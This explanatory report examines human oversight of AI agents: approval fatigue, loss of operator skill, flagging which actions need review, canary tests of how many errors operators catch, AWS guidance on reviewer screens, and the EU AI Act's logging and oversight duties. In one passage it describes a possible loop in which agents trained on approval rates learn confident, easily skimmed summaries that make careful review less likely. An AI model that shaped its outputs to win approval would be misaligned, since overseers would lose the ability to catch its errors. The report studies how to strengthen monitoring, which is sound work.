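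An approval prompt holds the action to give the operator time. But holding every action produces a long series of prompts that wears down the operator's attention, so improving the fourth step can harm the second.

### Oversight that wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this damage goes beyond tired people clicking "approve". Their slogan is that "oversight degrades the overseer", and the argument runs as follows:

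1. Good oversight needs attention, critical judgement, knowledge of the work and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing.
2. Current agents do most of the work and leave the person to watch a rapid stream of text and approve actions.
3. Watching and approving give people little practice in the abilities that oversight needs.
4. Those abilities therefore decline, leaving people least prepared for the rare failures in which they matter most.

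The last step repeats what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop that is specific to AI. It can occur only if developers treat approvals as evidence of good work, and so train or evaluate an agent partly on how often people approve what it does. Tired operators approve more readily when a summary is confident and easy to skim, so training may favour such summaries, which make careful review even less likely.

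The evidence for the third and fourth steps is less direct than the evidence for fatigue. It includes research on earlier automation, developers' reports of their own experience, and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity. None of this work followed operators of AI agents for months to see whether they get worse at catching errors. Anthropic's experiment shows a decline within a session, which a break might reverse.

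Fatigue and loss of skill also need different remedies. A tired operator needs a rest or fewer decisions to make. An operator who has forgotten how to diagnose slow servers needs practice, and taking decisions away could make the loss of skill worse. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend both breaks and regular work without AI.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent asks people to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. That is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that adaptation will fail. They also dispute that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that better tools are necessary, but argue that no interface improvement alone can fully deal with fatigue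 from long approval sessions, or with a mismatch between what the user can do and how the system operates. Those problems also require organisational changes.

### Fewer decisions, better chosen

A more hopeful reply is that people oversee badly because designers ask them to make too many decisions, and that fewer, better-chosen ones can restore their attention. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They want limits on what an agent may do without approval, automatic checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, and related actions grouped for a person to review together. Grouped review suits reversible work such as edits to a draft, but it would come too late for a payment that has already left the account.

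In the alarm example, an operator who reviews all 1,000 actions and stops dangerous ones at the testers' rate of 13.6% will stop about 1.4 of the 10. If the same operator sees only the 59 flagged actions, they must stop more than about 15% of the 9 real dangers among them to do better. No human then reviews the tenth dangerous action, which the flag missed. The selection should depend on the harm an unchecked action could do, as well as how unsure the agent is.

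The driverless-vehicle company Nuro tried a similar arrangement before auto mode existed, as described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. In Nuro's prototype, a small model approved routine actions automatically, about 90% of the time, and sent anything sensitive to a person. The account doesn't report whether people judged the remaining actions more accurately. The refusal rate for plans and the hospital experiment suggest they might, but neither shows how many dangerous agent actions an operator would catch.

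An organisation can measure how often its own operators notice errors by planting known ones, called canaries, and counting how many they catch. Anthropic's harmless swap of a prompt's text is one way to do this. Small tests give only a rough estimate. An operator who catches 3 of 20 canaries might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 5% to 36%. Pooling results across a team would narrow that range.

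Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed canary to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Other warning signs include reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, and operators who stop asking for more information as the stakes rise. These measurements can become workplace surveillance, and staff who know the target may learn to meet it without reviewing more carefully. Some users may also dislike the extra effort. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems that do less to prevent overreliance.

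### AWS guidance on the reviewer's screen

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings* distinguishes evaluators, who judge whether an agent's recommendation is correct, from gates, where a person decides whether to allow a high-risk action. An evaluator can use a score for how well the source material supports the recommendation. At a gate, the agent's own confidence is much less useful because the agent wouldn't have proposed the action if it had judged it wrong, so the reviewer needs signals from other systems.

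For the payment service, the approval prompt for the restart is a gate. The entries below are hypothetical.

| Signal | Text on the screen | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check | "No policy check covered this restart" | A policy can have gaps even when a check runs |
| Unusual behaviour | "Restarts usually cover one server; this one covers eight" | An unusual action may be right in an emergency |
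| Manipulation warning | "No suspicious instructions found in the request" | A scan can miss an attack |
| Similar past decisions | "Approved 12 of 12 times" | Earlier approvals may have been careless |

AWS recommends putting a plain-language explanation beside each number or flag, and warning reviewers if the agent's overall quality is declining. It also advises automating the checks that reviewers couldn't easily do in the time available, rather than those that take ten seconds by hand. This is sensible advice for reviewers short of time, but AWS cites no experiment on whether those who see these signals make better decisions.

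Two of AWS's recommendations could backfire. Past approvals are a useful baseline only if somebody reviewed those actions properly. If operators approved actions as often as users approve Claude Code's prompts, a history of similar decisions would nearly always favour approval. AWS also suggests flagging a decision when its confidence score differs sharply from the average for that type of operation, but a consistently overconfident agent would never trigger that flag.

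AWS shows reviewers the score and the recommendation together, but Mitchell and colleagues would sometimes have reviewers record their own view first, so that the agent's answer doesn't influence it. This takes longer, so it suits a disputed diagnosis better than a routine restart.

### Logs, information and oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for some of these design questions, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it.

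The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the systems' operation. The article doesn't mention tool calls or guardrail decisions. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the times of each use and the people who verified the result.

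The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to give the deploying organisation instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, the measures for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. The organisation could therefore have the accuracy figures without its operators ever seeing them on the screen.

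Human oversight has the most direct bearing on interface design. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must build high-risk systems, including suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies
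- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a halt in a safe state

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

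None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and set new dates after delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement.

| High-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under the EU product laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
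| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after it |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including those already in use | Compliance by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The payment agents might never fall under these rules. A system can be classed as high-risk if it is a safety component, but under the amending regulation, software meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency doesn't count as one. An agent that helps to make decisions about people could be high-risk for other reasons.

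*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional methods can't easily assess a requirement such as effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained on overreliance. The prompts in Anthropic's experiment would do well on that kind of checklist, because they displayed the command and let the tester refuse it, yet 910 of the 1,053 testers approved it. A regulator that took "effectively" literally would also ask deployers how many planted errors their staff catch.
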